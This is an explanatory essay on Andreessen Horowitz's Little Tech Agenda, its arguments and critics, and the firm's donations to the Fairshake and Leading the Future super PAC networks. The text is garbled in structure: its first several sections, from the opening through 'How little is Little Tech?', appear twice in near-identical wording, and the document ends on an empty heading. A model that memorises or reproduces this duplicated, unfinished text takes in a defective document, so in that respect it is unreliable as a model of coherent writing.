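# Andreessen Horowitz's Little Tech Agenda and its political spending on crypto and AI

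## What does the Little Tech Agenda say, and why did the firm enter politics?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. Its political programme dates from July 2024, when Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) promised in *The Little Tech Agenda* to support politicians who support technology startups and to oppose politicians who oppose them. "Little Tech" is their term for startups, as opposed to established Big Tech companies. The firm and its founders are also among the largest funders of two super PAC networks, Fairshake for the crypto industry and Leading the Future for AI. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It reports its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

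A venture capital firm raises money from university endowments and similar institutions, buys shares in young companies, and collects a management fee plus a share of any profit, known as carried interest. Most startups return little, so a few very large successes have to make up for the rest. Not Boring's *a16z*, an essay by the investor and writer Packy McCormick, gives a 2009 estimate by Andreessen Horowitz's founders that about 15 technology companies a year went on to reach $100 million in annual revenue, and that those 15 produced roughly 97% of the stock market value of all the companies founded that year. The profit turns into cash only when somebody buys the shares, usually because the startup lists on a stock exchange or a bigger company acquires it. Andreessen Horowitz's first fund held $300 million. By March 2026 the firm managed $106 billion, according to Newcomer's *The Week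 In Short*.

### From crypto lobbying to "one issue voters"

The firm entered politics because of crypto. It had launched its first crypto fund in 2018 and raised $4.5 billion for its fourth in 2022. In October 2022 the crypto arm hired Collin McCune as its head of government affairs. McCune, the crypto partner Chris Dixon and several founders made repeated trips to Washington to explain the technology and warn against regulating it out of existence. According to Not Boring, a venture firm took on this work because banks and large technology companies had their own lobbyists, while no crypto company, except possibly the exchange Coinbase, could afford to do it alone. McCune now runs government affairs for the whole firm, including its work on AI.

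On 14 December 2023, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would back political candidates for the first time. "We are non-partisan, one issue voters," he wrote, and the issue was whether a candidate supported "an optimistic technology-enabled future". Horowitz accepted some regulation. He credited the internet rules of the 1990s with letting an industry thrive while protecting consumers, blamed nuclear regulation for killing another, and asked for clear crypto rules to remove bad actors. On AI, he wanted systems to obey existing law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations a computer performs, and lawmakers sometimes use their number to measure an AI model's size. Matt Perault, who works on policy at the firm, later made the same distinction in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, arguing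 that the law should address harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, doubted that much had changed. In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, Karpf (2023) pointed out that Andreessen had donated to politicians for years, and a company that funds candidates who are good for its investments is behaving like any other corporate donor. But the firm's test for politicians did change between December and the following July. Horowitz had asked whether candidates favoured technology, while the agenda's test is whether they favour a class of companies. A politician can be enthusiastic about AI and still fail the second test by wanting startups to follow the same rules as Google.

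### The argument

Andreessen and Horowitz open by arguing that America led the twentieth century in technology, economic strength and military power, and that each supports the others. In their account, technology powers the economy and the armed forces, economic growth pays for technology and the military, and military dominance keeps all of it safe. They call startups the "vanguard" of the technology. They acknowledge that universities, corporate labs and long-term public research money played key roles, but their examples run from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla.

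The founders argue that a startup has to compete with companies that have better brands, more customers and far more money, and that can also "wire the government" against it. This argument relies on the idea of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. The founders say that every dominant company was once a startup, and that after succeeding it blocks new startups from doing the same. In their view, this leads to monopolies and cartels, and then to stagnation. As evidence, they cite productivity growth that is lower today than before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers and the internet, and soaring prices in education, health care and housing. They add that slow growth also poisons politics, since one group can then gain only by taking from another.

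The founders argue that startups need a political defender because big companies show up in Washington and startups as an industry do not. They sort politicians into three groups. The firm supports those who support Little Tech, opposes those who oppose it, and works "in good faith" with those in the middle, who want to be supportive but have concerns. A politician's party and positions on other issues do not matter.

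Six grievances make up the charge that the government has turned hostile:

- Regulatory agencies have a green light to hobble new industries such as blockchain through investigations, prosecutions and threats.
- The agencies are getting the same green light for AI "in real time".
- They press banks to cut off startups and founders whom they dislike.
- They block big companies from buying startups.
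- The government favours incumbents when it buys for defence and intelligence.
- It proposes a tax on unrealised capital gains.

The Little Tech Agenda puts its complaints about blockchain policy and AI policy side by side, and the second largely repeats the first in the present tense. The founders see the coming fight over AI as a repeat of the one they already had over crypto.

The agenda's positive programme is broader. It calls for regulatory reform in health care, education and housing, a manufacturing sector rebuilt around automation and AI, new defence companies, more nuclear power, more high-skilled immigration, and a government-wide effort to help American technology companies succeed abroad. Much of this would require the government to do more, as a customer or as a sponsor, so the agenda is not purely libertarian.

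### Where the argument strains

The founders say productivity growth has been weak for about fifty years, but they complain that the government is "now far more hostile" to startups than it used to be. A recent rise in hostility cannot explain a slowdown that began decades earlier. Regulatory capture in health care or housing might explain part of it, but those industries appear in the founders' programme and not in their grievances.

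The capture theory, which predicts that incumbents are behind the rules that hurt startups, also fits few of the grievances. It fits defence purchasing well, but the founders name no incumbent that asked for the agencies' treatment of crypto and AI, the pressure on banks or the tax. *The Precautionary Empire*, a later a16z text, fills some of this gap with the old story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which idealists campaign for a rule and opportunists profit from it. In this case, advocacy groups are the idealists and incumbents get the protection. That is possible, but it would need to be shown case by case, since a rule can help an incumbent and also protect the public.

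The complaint about acquisitions is the most awkward, because the firm's founders spend several paragraphs on incumbents that stifle young startups and then object that regulators will not let those incumbents buy them. A reasonable defence is that investors fund a startup more readily if they expect that Google or Microsoft might one day buy it, so blocking such sales could mean fewer startups. But a sale also removes a possible rival to the buyer, and the founders do not weigh these two effects against each other. A venture firm has a simpler reason to favour acquisitions, which are one of the ways it gets paid. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, an AI coding company, for $60 billion in stock, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for around $8 billion. Newcomer estimated that the two deals together were worth more than $8 billion to a16z, which had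 invested about $320 million.

A tax on unrealised gains charges owners for the rise in value of assets they have not sold. This creates a practical problem for startup shares, since the owner may owe cash on a paper valuation and have no easy way to sell. The firm's founders make the stronger claim that the tax "would absolutely kill" both startups and the venture capital industry, but they give no argument for it. Founders and investors like them would pay the tax, because they hold the shares.

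### Karpf's objection and the best reply

Six days after the agenda appeared, Karpf (2024) called it "just a VC wish list" in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. Karpf argued that the firm wants the crypto industry to regulate itself because it holds crypto, and wants light regulation of AI because it holds AI startups. It also wants government contracts for its companies and low taxes for its partners, and it dislikes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with something it owns. Karpf explained regulators' interest in startups differently from the agenda, arguing that some startups break the law or sell products that do not work. The Federal Trade Commission had just warned AI companies not to misrepresent what their products could do.

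*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) later gave this explanation some support with a survey of 18 of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, a campaign group. They include a company that runs fake accounts to pass off AI-generated advertisements as posts by real people, and a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models. The survey shows that a startup can attract a regulator's attention without any help from an incumbent, but Johnston picked the most notorious cases, so it cannot show how common they are.

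Not Boring makes the best case for the firm while conceding its financial motive. It argues that venture capital firms should do the lobbying because they profit when new companies succeed, whereas incumbents won't do it and startups should not spend their limited money on it. This is a sound account of a familiar problem. Thousands of small companies would each gain a little from better rules, but none would gain enough to pay for a campaign, while an investor with shares in hundreds of them would. McCormick, who writes Not Boring, acknowledges that he is a friend of the firm. He advised its crypto arm for more than two years, and Andreessen has invested in his fund.

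In an interview with Lawfare, Perault said that the firm was not seeking "special handouts or favors". He argued that a complicated rule takes roughly the same effort to understand whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, and that Facebook's policy team alone had hundreds of people by the time he left it. That argument holds whoever makes it, and Karpf does not answer it. But it only supports sparing small companies, and one can accept it while wanting strict rules for large ones. The firm's campaign against SB 1047, the 2024 California bill aimed at the most expensive AI models, is therefore a better test of the firm's reasoning than the agenda is.

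John O'Farrell, a more sympathetic critic, was the first general partner the founders hired from outside. He left the firm in 2025 and still has money in its funds. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, O'Farrell (2026) agrees that bad regulation could hobble AI but objects to the election spending. He thinks it serves to intimidate politicians who take up AI regulation, and that the industry would get better laws by "engaging seriously and earning trust".

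### How little is Little Tech?

The reply from shared interest works as long as the firm's interests are those of startups, which its holdings make doubtful. McCormick's *The Power Brokers*, the version of the essay on the firm's site, lists a16z as an investor in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies, among them OpenAI, SpaceX, xAI, Databricks, Stripe and Waymo. Databricks, a data company that investors valued at $134 billion, makes up 23% of the net asset value of all the firm's funds. Of the $32.9 billion the firm raised between 2018 and 2024, $14.3 billion went to funds for late-stage companies.

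Most of a16z's portfolio companies may well be small, but much of the portfolio's value is in large ones. The agenda sets no limit on a startup's size or age, and it uses SpaceX and Tesla as examples, so the label can cover almost any company that is not yet as dominant as Google. A rule that applied only to the largest AI developers would spare most startups but affect companies that a16z partly owns. However, the firm also needs new companies for its next funds and does not know which ones will succeed, so it has a reason to keep markets open as well as a reason to protect its existing investments.

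Andreessen also has a duty to a Big Tech company. He has been a director of Meta since June 2008, according to the company's *Management* page, and he also sits on Coinbase's board. Meta shareholders re-elected him in May 2026 with about 4.77 billion votes in favour and 202 million withheld, according to Boardroom Alpha.

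## What does the Little Tech Agenda say, and why did the firm enter politics?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in 2009. Its political programme dates from July 2024, when the founders promised in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) to support politicians who support technology startups and to oppose politicians who oppose them. They call startups "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the established companies of Big Tech. The firm and its founders are among the largest funders of two super PAC networks, Fairshake for the crypto industry and Leading the Future for AI. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

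A venture capital firm raises money from university endowments and similar institutions and uses it to buy shares in young companies. It collects a management fee and keeps a share of any profit, called carried interest. Most startups return little, so a few very large successes have to make up for the rest. In 2009, Andreessen Horowitz's founders estimated that about 15 technology companies a year went on to reach $100 million in annual revenue, according to Not Boring's *a16z*, an essay by the investor and writer Packy McCormick. They estimated that those 15 produced roughly 97% of the stock market value of all the companies founded that year. A venture firm receives its profit in cash only when it sells its shares, usually because the startup lists on a stock exchange or a bigger company acquires it. Andreessen Horowitz's first fund held $300 million, and by March 2026 the firm managed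 $106 billion, according to Newcomer's *The Week In Short*.

### From crypto lobbying to "one issue voters"

The firm entered politics because of crypto. It launched its first crypto fund in 2018 and raised $4.5 billion for its fourth in 2022. In October 2022 the crypto arm hired Collin McCune as its head of government affairs. McCune, the crypto partner Chris Dixon and some founders made repeated trips to Washington to explain the technology and warn against regulating it out of existence. According to Not Boring, a venture firm took this on because banks and large technology companies had their own lobbyists, while no crypto company, except possibly the exchange Coinbase, could afford the work alone. McCune now runs government affairs for the whole firm, including its work on AI.

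On 14 December 2023, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would back political candidates for the first time. "We are non-partisan, one issue voters," he wrote, and the issue was whether a candidate supported "an optimistic technology-enabled future". Horowitz accepted some regulation. He credited the internet rules of the 1990s with letting an industry thrive while protecting consumers, cited nuclear power as an example of how regulation can kill an industry, and asked for clear crypto rules to remove bad actors. He wanted AI systems to behave within the law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that a computer performs, and lawmakers sometimes use their number to measure an AI model's size. Matt Perault, who works on policy at the firm, later made the same distinction in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little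 Tech, Big Challenges*, arguing that the law should address harmful uses of AI and not regulate its development.

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, doubted that much had changed. Karpf (2023) pointed out in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* that Andreessen had donated to politicians for years, and a company that funds candidates who are good for its investments is behaving like any other corporate donor. But the firm's test for politicians did change between December and the following July. Horowitz had asked whether candidates favoured technology. Under the agenda, they have to favour startups in particular, and a politician can be enthusiastic about AI and still want startups to follow the same rules as Google.

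### The argument

Andreessen and Horowitz begin by arguing that America led the twentieth century in technology, economic strength and military power. In their account, technology powers the economy and the armed forces, economic growth pays for technology and the military, and military dominance keeps all of it safe. They call startups the "vanguard" of the technology. They grant that universities, corporate labs and long-term public research money also mattered, but their examples run from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla.

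A startup has to compete with companies that have better brands, more customers and far more money, and that can also "wire the government" against it. The firm's founders describe this as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. They argue that every dominant company was once a startup but now blocks others from rising the same way, which leads to monopolies and cartels, and then to stagnation. As evidence, they cite productivity growth that is lower today than before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers and the internet, and soaring prices in education, health care and housing. They add that slow growth also damages politics, since one group can then gain only by taking from another.

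The firm's founders argue that startups need a defender because big companies show up in Washington and startups as an industry do not. They sort politicians into three groups. The firm supports those who support Little Tech, opposes those who oppose it, and works "in good faith" with those in the middle who want to be supportive but have concerns. It does not consider a politician's party or positions on other issues.

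Six grievances make up the charge that the government has turned hostile:

- Regulatory agencies have a green light to hobble new industries such as blockchain through investigations, prosecutions and threats.
- The agencies are getting the same green light for AI "in real time".
- They press banks to cut off startups and founders whom they dislike.
- They block big companies from buying startups.
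- The government favours incumbents when it buys for defence and intelligence.
- It proposes a tax on unrealised capital gains.

The Little Tech Agenda follows its complaint about blockchain with nearly the same complaint about AI, this time in the present tense. The founders see the coming fight over AI as a repeat of the one they already had over crypto.

The agenda's positive proposals are broader, covering regulatory reform in health care, education and housing; a manufacturing sector rebuilt around automation and AI; new defence companies; more nuclear power; more high-skilled immigration; and a government-wide effort to help American technology companies succeed abroad. Much of this would have the government do more, as a customer or sponsor, so the agenda is not simply libertarian.

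### Where the argument strains

The founders say productivity growth has been weak for about fifty years, but the hostility they describe is recent. They say the government is "now far more hostile" to startups than it used to be. Recent hostility cannot explain a slowdown that began decades earlier. Regulatory capture in health care or housing might explain part of it, but the founders include those industries in their programme without mentioning them in their grievances.

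The capture theory also fits few of the grievances. If it is right, incumbents should have pushed for the rules that hurt startups. Defence purchasing fits well, but the founders name no incumbent that asked for the agencies' treatment of crypto and AI, the pressure on banks or the tax. a16z's later *The Precautionary Empire* partly fills this gap with the story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which idealists campaign for a rule and opportunists profit from it. That may well happen, but the firm would need to show it case by case, since a rule that helps an incumbent can also protect the public.

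The complaint about acquisitions is the most awkward, because the founders spend several paragraphs accusing incumbents of crushing startups and then object that regulators will not let those incumbents buy them. The founders could reasonably reply that investors fund a company more readily if they expect that Google or Microsoft might one day buy it, so blocking such sales could mean fewer startups. But a sale also removes a possible rival to the buyer, and the founders do not weigh the two effects against each other. A venture firm also has a simpler reason to favour acquisitions, which are one of the ways it makes money. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, an AI coding company, for $60 billion in stock, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for around $8 billion. Newcomer estimated that the two deals were worth more than $8 billion to a16z, on about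 $320 million invested.

A tax on unrealised gains charges owners for the rise in value of assets they have not sold. This is a practical problem for startup shares, because the owner may owe cash on a paper valuation and have no easy way to sell. The firm's founders go further and write, without giving an argument, that the tax "would absolutely kill" both startups and the venture capital industry. Startup founders and investors like Andreessen and Horowitz would pay the tax, because they hold the shares.

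### Karpf's objection and the best reply

Six days after the agenda appeared, Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, called it "just a VC wish list". Karpf argued that the firm wants the crypto industry to regulate itself because it holds crypto, and wants light regulation of AI because it holds AI startups. It also wants government contracts for its companies and low taxes for its partners, he wrote, and dislikes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with something it owns. Karpf also offered a different explanation for regulators' interest in startups, which is that some of them sell things that do not work or break the law. The Federal Trade Commission had just warned AI companies not to misrepresent what their products could do.

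Johnston (2026) later gave this explanation some support in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, which surveys 18 of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, a campaign group. The investments include a company that runs fake accounts to pass off AI-generated advertisements as posts by real people, and a platform that hosts thousands of deepfake models. Johnston picked the most notorious cases, so the survey doesn't show how common they are. But companies like these can attract a regulator's attention without an incumbent's involvement.

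The best defense of the firm's lobbying is that venture capital firms should lobby for startups because they profit when new companies succeed. Not Boring argues that incumbents won't do this lobbying and that startups shouldn't spend their limited money on it. The argument is sound. Thousands of small companies would each gain a little from better rules, but none would gain enough to pay for a campaign, while an investor with shares in hundreds of them would. McCormick, who writes Not Boring, is openly a friend of the firm. He advised its crypto arm for more than two years, and Andreessen has put money into his fund.

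Perault told Lawfare that the firm was not seeking "special handouts or favors". He also argues that complicated rules take time and money to work out, and startups have little of either. Facebook's policy team, by contrast, had hundreds of people by the time he left it, he told the Technology Policy Institute. His argument holds regardless of who makes it, and Karpf does not answer it. But it is an argument for sparing small companies, and one can accept it and still want strict rules for large ones. The firm's campaign against SB 1047, the 2024 California bill aimed at the most expensive AI models, is therefore a better test of its reasoning than the agenda.

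John O'Farrell, a more sympathetic critic, was the first general partner the founders hired from outside. He left in 2025 and still has money in the firm's funds. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, O'Farrell (2026) agrees that bad regulation could hobble AI but objects to the election spending. He argues that it serves to intimidate politicians who take up AI regulation, and that the industry would get better laws by "engaging seriously and earning trust".

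### How little is Little Tech?

The appeal to shared interest depends on the firm wanting what startups want, and its holdings make this doubtful. *The Power Brokers*, the version of McCormick's essay on the firm's site, lists a16z as an investor in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX, xAI, Stripe and Waymo, which Google's parent company controls. Databricks, a data company valued at $134 billion in its latest fundraising, makes up 23% of the net asset value of all the firm's funds. By Not Boring's count, $14.3 billion of the $32.9 billion the firm raised between 2018 and 2024 went to funds for late-stage companies.

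Most companies in a16z's portfolio may well be small, but large ones account for much of its value. The agenda sets no limit on a startup's size or age, and its examples include SpaceX and Tesla, so the label can cover very large companies. A rule that applied only to the largest AI developers would spare most startups but affect companies that a16z partly owns. The firm therefore has a reason to protect its existing investments. It also has a reason to keep markets open, because it needs new companies for its next funds and does not know which ones will succeed.

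Andreessen also has a duty to a Big Tech company. Meta's *Management* page lists him as a director of Meta since June 2008 and as a director of Coinbase. According to Boardroom Alpha, Meta's shareholders re-elected him in May 2026 with about 4.77 billion votes in favour and 202 million withheld. A director has to serve the company's shareholders, so his two roles conflict wherever Meta would gain from the kind of barrier that the agenda condemns.

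The firm has nonetheless found common ground with incumbents on AI policy. In November 2024 its founders signed a joint statement with Microsoft's two top executives, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) says that Little Tech and Big Tech "can work successfully together" on policy, and that governments should regulate AI only where the benefits outweigh the costs. Microsoft's support for that limit would be surprising if AI rules protected incumbents from startups.

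*Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is investigating whether a16z partners improperly sit on the boards of competing companies. Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and his partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Both companies sell software for handling large volumes of data. The relevant section of the Clayton Act of 1914 is meant to keep competitors independent of one another. The department has made no final decision and may take no action.

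### The Trump endorsement

On 16 July 2024, eleven days after publishing the agenda, the founders backed Donald Trump for president. "For little tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said in a video, according to Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*. Both men said they had long been Democrats. They planned to donate personally, not through the firm. Andreessen later gave $4.5 million to one pro-Trump super PAC, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm.

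Read literally, the pledge allows this. A one-issue voter can still choose a candidate without regard to party, and in *Trump Vs. Biden*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates on startups, crypto, AI and tax before naming their choice. The agenda also covers only "our political efforts as a firm", which leaves the partners free to spend their own money as they like. Fairshake, the main recipient of the firm's political money at the time, has a Republican and a Democratic arm.

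A president decides about far more than startups, and a donor who backs one for a single reason also helps to bring about the other decisions. The line between the founders and the firm is also not very clear. The founders made their case on the firm's podcast, using its slogan, and FEC records attribute the $44 million that the firm had by then given Fairshake to the two of them equally.

The firm has had unusual access to government since the endorsement. Andreessen now sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, and a former a16z partner, Sriram Krishnan, advised the White House on AI until June 2026, as the Revolving Door Project documents. In June 2026 Andreessen also joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon on strategy and purchases. The appointment is legal, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line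 blurs*, notes that his firm has billions at stake in decisions the board helps to shape. In 2024 the founders' reason for entering politics was that startups were not represented in Washington. That is no longer true of a16z or the companies it owns, though startups with other investors may be no better represented than before.

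## How much has the firm given to Fairshake and Leading the Future, and how are the two connected?

Andreessen Horowitz has given about $94.5 million to Fairshake since December 2023 and $50 million to Leading the Future since August 2025. Published totals differ because most cover a single election cycle, and sources use different start dates for a cycle.

A week after Horowitz's post on politics, a16z crypto's *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC* announced the firm's first gift to Fairshake and said the firm would not control how Fairshake spent it. On 30 May 2024 Chris Dixon announced another $25 million, which brought the total to $47 million (Schwartz 2024, *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push*), so the earlier gifts came to $22 million.

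On 4 November 2024, the day before the election, the firm promised Fairshake and its affiliates more than $23 million for the 2026 midterms, according to Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024). Citation Needed's *FairShake* lists a further $24 million from the firm on 10 December 2025. That page is part of a database of technology money run by Molly White, a critic of the crypto industry.

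Andreessen Horowitz gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million on 22 August 2025, according to the PAC's FEC filing for 2025, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* reports a second $25 million from the firm on 11 February 2026.

| Date given or announced | Recipient | Amount | Running total for both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From December 2023 | Fairshake | $22 million | $22 million |
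| 30 May 2024 | Fairshake | $25 million | $47 million |
| 6 November 2024 | Fairshake | about $23.5 million | $70.5 million |
| 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | $25 million | $95.5 million |
| 10 December 2025 | Fairshake | $24 million | $119.5 million |
| 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future | $25 million | $144.5 million |

The Fairshake rows include small sums to Fairshake's affiliates. Citation Needed's tallies in December 2026 showed no later gifts from the firm to either network.

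### Why the published totals differ

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the firm and its founders had made more than $115.5 million in political donations for the midterm cycle, more than any other donor. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* reports that $47.5 million of this went to Fairshake. Duong (2026), a researcher at the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, calculated a total of $74 million for the main crypto and AI committees since January 2025.

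Gifts from late 2024 explain more than half of the gap. Duong's $74 million consists of $50 million for Leading the Future and the $24 million that Fairshake received in December 2025. The Times counts $23.5 million more for Fairshake, which matches the "over $23 million" from November 2024. Coinlive, relaying the Times analysis, dates that money to 6 November, the day after the election. The Times evidently counted it towards the midterms, while Duong's count began eight weeks later.

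The other $18 million or so went outside the two networks. The firm and its founders gave $12 million to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC, and Andreessen gave $900,000 to the Republican National Committee. About $5 million went to other recipients. Follow the Crypto, which tracks gifts by the firm and its partners, lists $479,534 for the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, $188,600 for the Senate Democrats' committee, and smaller sums for dozens of members of Congress from both parties.

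The November 2024 gift is also easy to count twice. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, puts the founders' gifts to crypto super PACs in the previous cycle at $70 million, which is roughly the first $47 million plus the November gift. The Times's $47.5 million also includes the November gift, so adding the two figures would give a Fairshake total of $117.5 million, about $23 million too high. Chapman and Allison found $44 million in FEC records in July 2024, when the firm was already claiming $47 million. The firm's figure includes Fairshake's affiliates, which probably explains the difference.

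Little changed over the summer of 2026. RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026) reposted an August version of the Times list, which puts Andreessen and Horowitz at $115.3 million, still ahead of George and Alex Soros at $103.7 million.

### Who is the legal donor?

News reports often name the firm's two founders as the donors. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reports that each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future in 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the whole $50 million as donations by individuals, "not from the company itself".

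The FEC filing contradicts this for 2025. Leading the Future names the donor as A16Z Capital Management, LLC. Two more entries for the same day list $12.5 million under each founder's name, labeled "partnership attribution". These entries identify the people behind the company's gift, and the super PAC doesn't count them in its total. It received $50.1 million in contributions that year: $25 million from the company, $25 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. Separate gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz would have brought the total to $75.1 million.

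The firm had complained about the same confusion in August 2024. a16z crypto explained that the FEC's databases show "memo items" for a company's owners next to the company's own gift, so anyone who adds them up counts the money twice. It said that the firm, not the founders, had given to Fairshake up to then. The complaint is fair and applies equally to the 2025 entries for Leading the Future. The gifts of December 2025 and February 2026 also appear as equal sums under both names on the same day, so the firm is probably the legal donor there too.

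The founders could describe their support for Trump in 2024 as personal, but the $25 million that launched Leading the Future came from the firm.

### Money announced and money received

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million. According to the Brennan Center, Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged half and the Brockmans the other half. The group later claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that by April 2026 the group and its affiliates together claimed more than $140 million.

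The network's receipts are much smaller, at about $75.9 million, or 54% of the $140 million. The super PAC took in $50.1 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, when all of the money came from the firm and its founders. Its Republican arm, American Mission, and its Democratic arm, Think Big, together raised another $750,000 from outside donors. Citation Needed gives a higher total of $80.8 million, but this appears to count a $5 million transfer from the super PAC to Think Big as new money.

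The Brockmans account for part of the shortfall. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that they paid $25 million in September 2025, and that Greg Brockman later withdrew a second $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. If the $140 million included that second $25 million, about $39 million remains unexplained. Some of it may have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors, or to committees that work only in state elections. Some may be unpaid pledges.

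Andreessen Horowitz paid its pledge to Leading the Future in full. It therefore supplied about two-thirds of the network's disclosed receipts, though the launch had implied an even split with the Brockmans. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

The firm accounts for a smaller share of Fairshake's money than of Leading the Future's. Citation Needed credits Coinbase with $64.3 million of Fairshake's $147.1 million in the 2026 cycle, the payments company Ripple with $48.5 million and Andreessen Horowitz with $24 million. The firm's share is therefore 16%, or a little over a quarter with the November 2024 gift added. Without the firm's money, Fairshake could carry on, while Leading the Future would have had about $26 million.

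### The method

Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in the 2024 cycle, by Duong's count. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) describes Fairshake's model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and giving money to allies or possible allies in both parties.

Fairshake spent just over $11 million on federal campaigns between January 2023 and April 2024, including $10 million to oppose Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, according to Blockworks' *A16z backs crypto super PACs with $25M donation* (2024). Porter lost the March primary to Adam Schiff. Schiff was a strong opponent, so her defeat does not show that the money decided the race. The attack came eight months before the general election, when Fairshake still had most of its budget and other candidates had plenty of time to notice.

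Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto sceptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. When Brown lost his seat in November 2024, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Fairshake also supported Democrats in close Senate races that year, including Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego.

Most of the races Fairshake enters are much safer. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which the super PAC gives modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. The money rewards friendly politicians and raises Fairshake's win rate, which it claimed was 91% for 2024. That rate is weak evidence that the spending had an effect, but it may still worry a member of Congress who is deciding whether to vote against the industry. White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage comes from such fear.

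Unspent money can have a similar effect. Duong notes that the crypto and AI committees often boast to the press about their reserves, which then become news, as in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). This also gives a network a reason to publicise pledges, because a state legislator thinking about an AI bill can't easily find out how much of an announced $140 million exists.

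Both networks divide their spending by party. Fairshake's Republican arm is Defend American Jobs and its Democratic arm is Protect Progress. Each arm can spend in its own party's primaries, which decide many safe seats, and voters there see ads from a group that appears to be on their side. Leading the Future copied the arrangement. In October 2026 its network added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favour new data centres.

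The advertisements rarely mention the industry that pays for them. According to Duong, Think Big promoted two Illinois Democrats, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, by citing their past votes for the Affordable Care Act. In New York it spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who was running for Congress and supported AI regulation. Its advertisements attacked Bores over the data company Palantir's work for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, backs Leading the Future.

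Campaigns are free to talk about whatever moves voters, and most do, but the firm's stated purpose is to win support for policies that help startups. An attack over immigration enforcement may defeat an opponent of those policies, but it does not persuade voters that the policies are good and cannot give the winner a mandate for them.

### Shared staff, backers and races

Josh Vlasto is the most direct connection between the two networks. He leads Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt and is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Vlasto used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt was digital director for the Republican Mitt Romney and runs a conservative consulting firm. Between them they know the consultants and donors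 of both parties, which is useful to a network that wants Congress to set one national standard for AI.

Andreessen Horowitz is the only large donor to both Fairshake and Leading the Future. Many of the other large donors are companies it has invested in, or people who run them. Its portfolio includes Coinbase, Ripple and OpenAI, whose president is the second-largest donor to Leading the Future. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts OpenAI's value at close to $1 trillion, so its president has good reason to want rules that suit the biggest developers. Those rules might also suit startups, but the shared funding is no guarantee that they would.

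The networks overlap less in the races they choose. Citation Needed counts 89 races for Fairshake and 50 for Leading the Future in the 2026 cycle. The eight candidates Fairshake spent the most on are in different races from Leading the Future's top eight. Duong found only a handful of shared races. In one, a New York House primary, Protect Progress and Think Big both supported the Democrat Ritchie Torres. The two networks seem to share a strategist, a funder and a method without running a joint list of candidates.

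### Conway and the two-party fund

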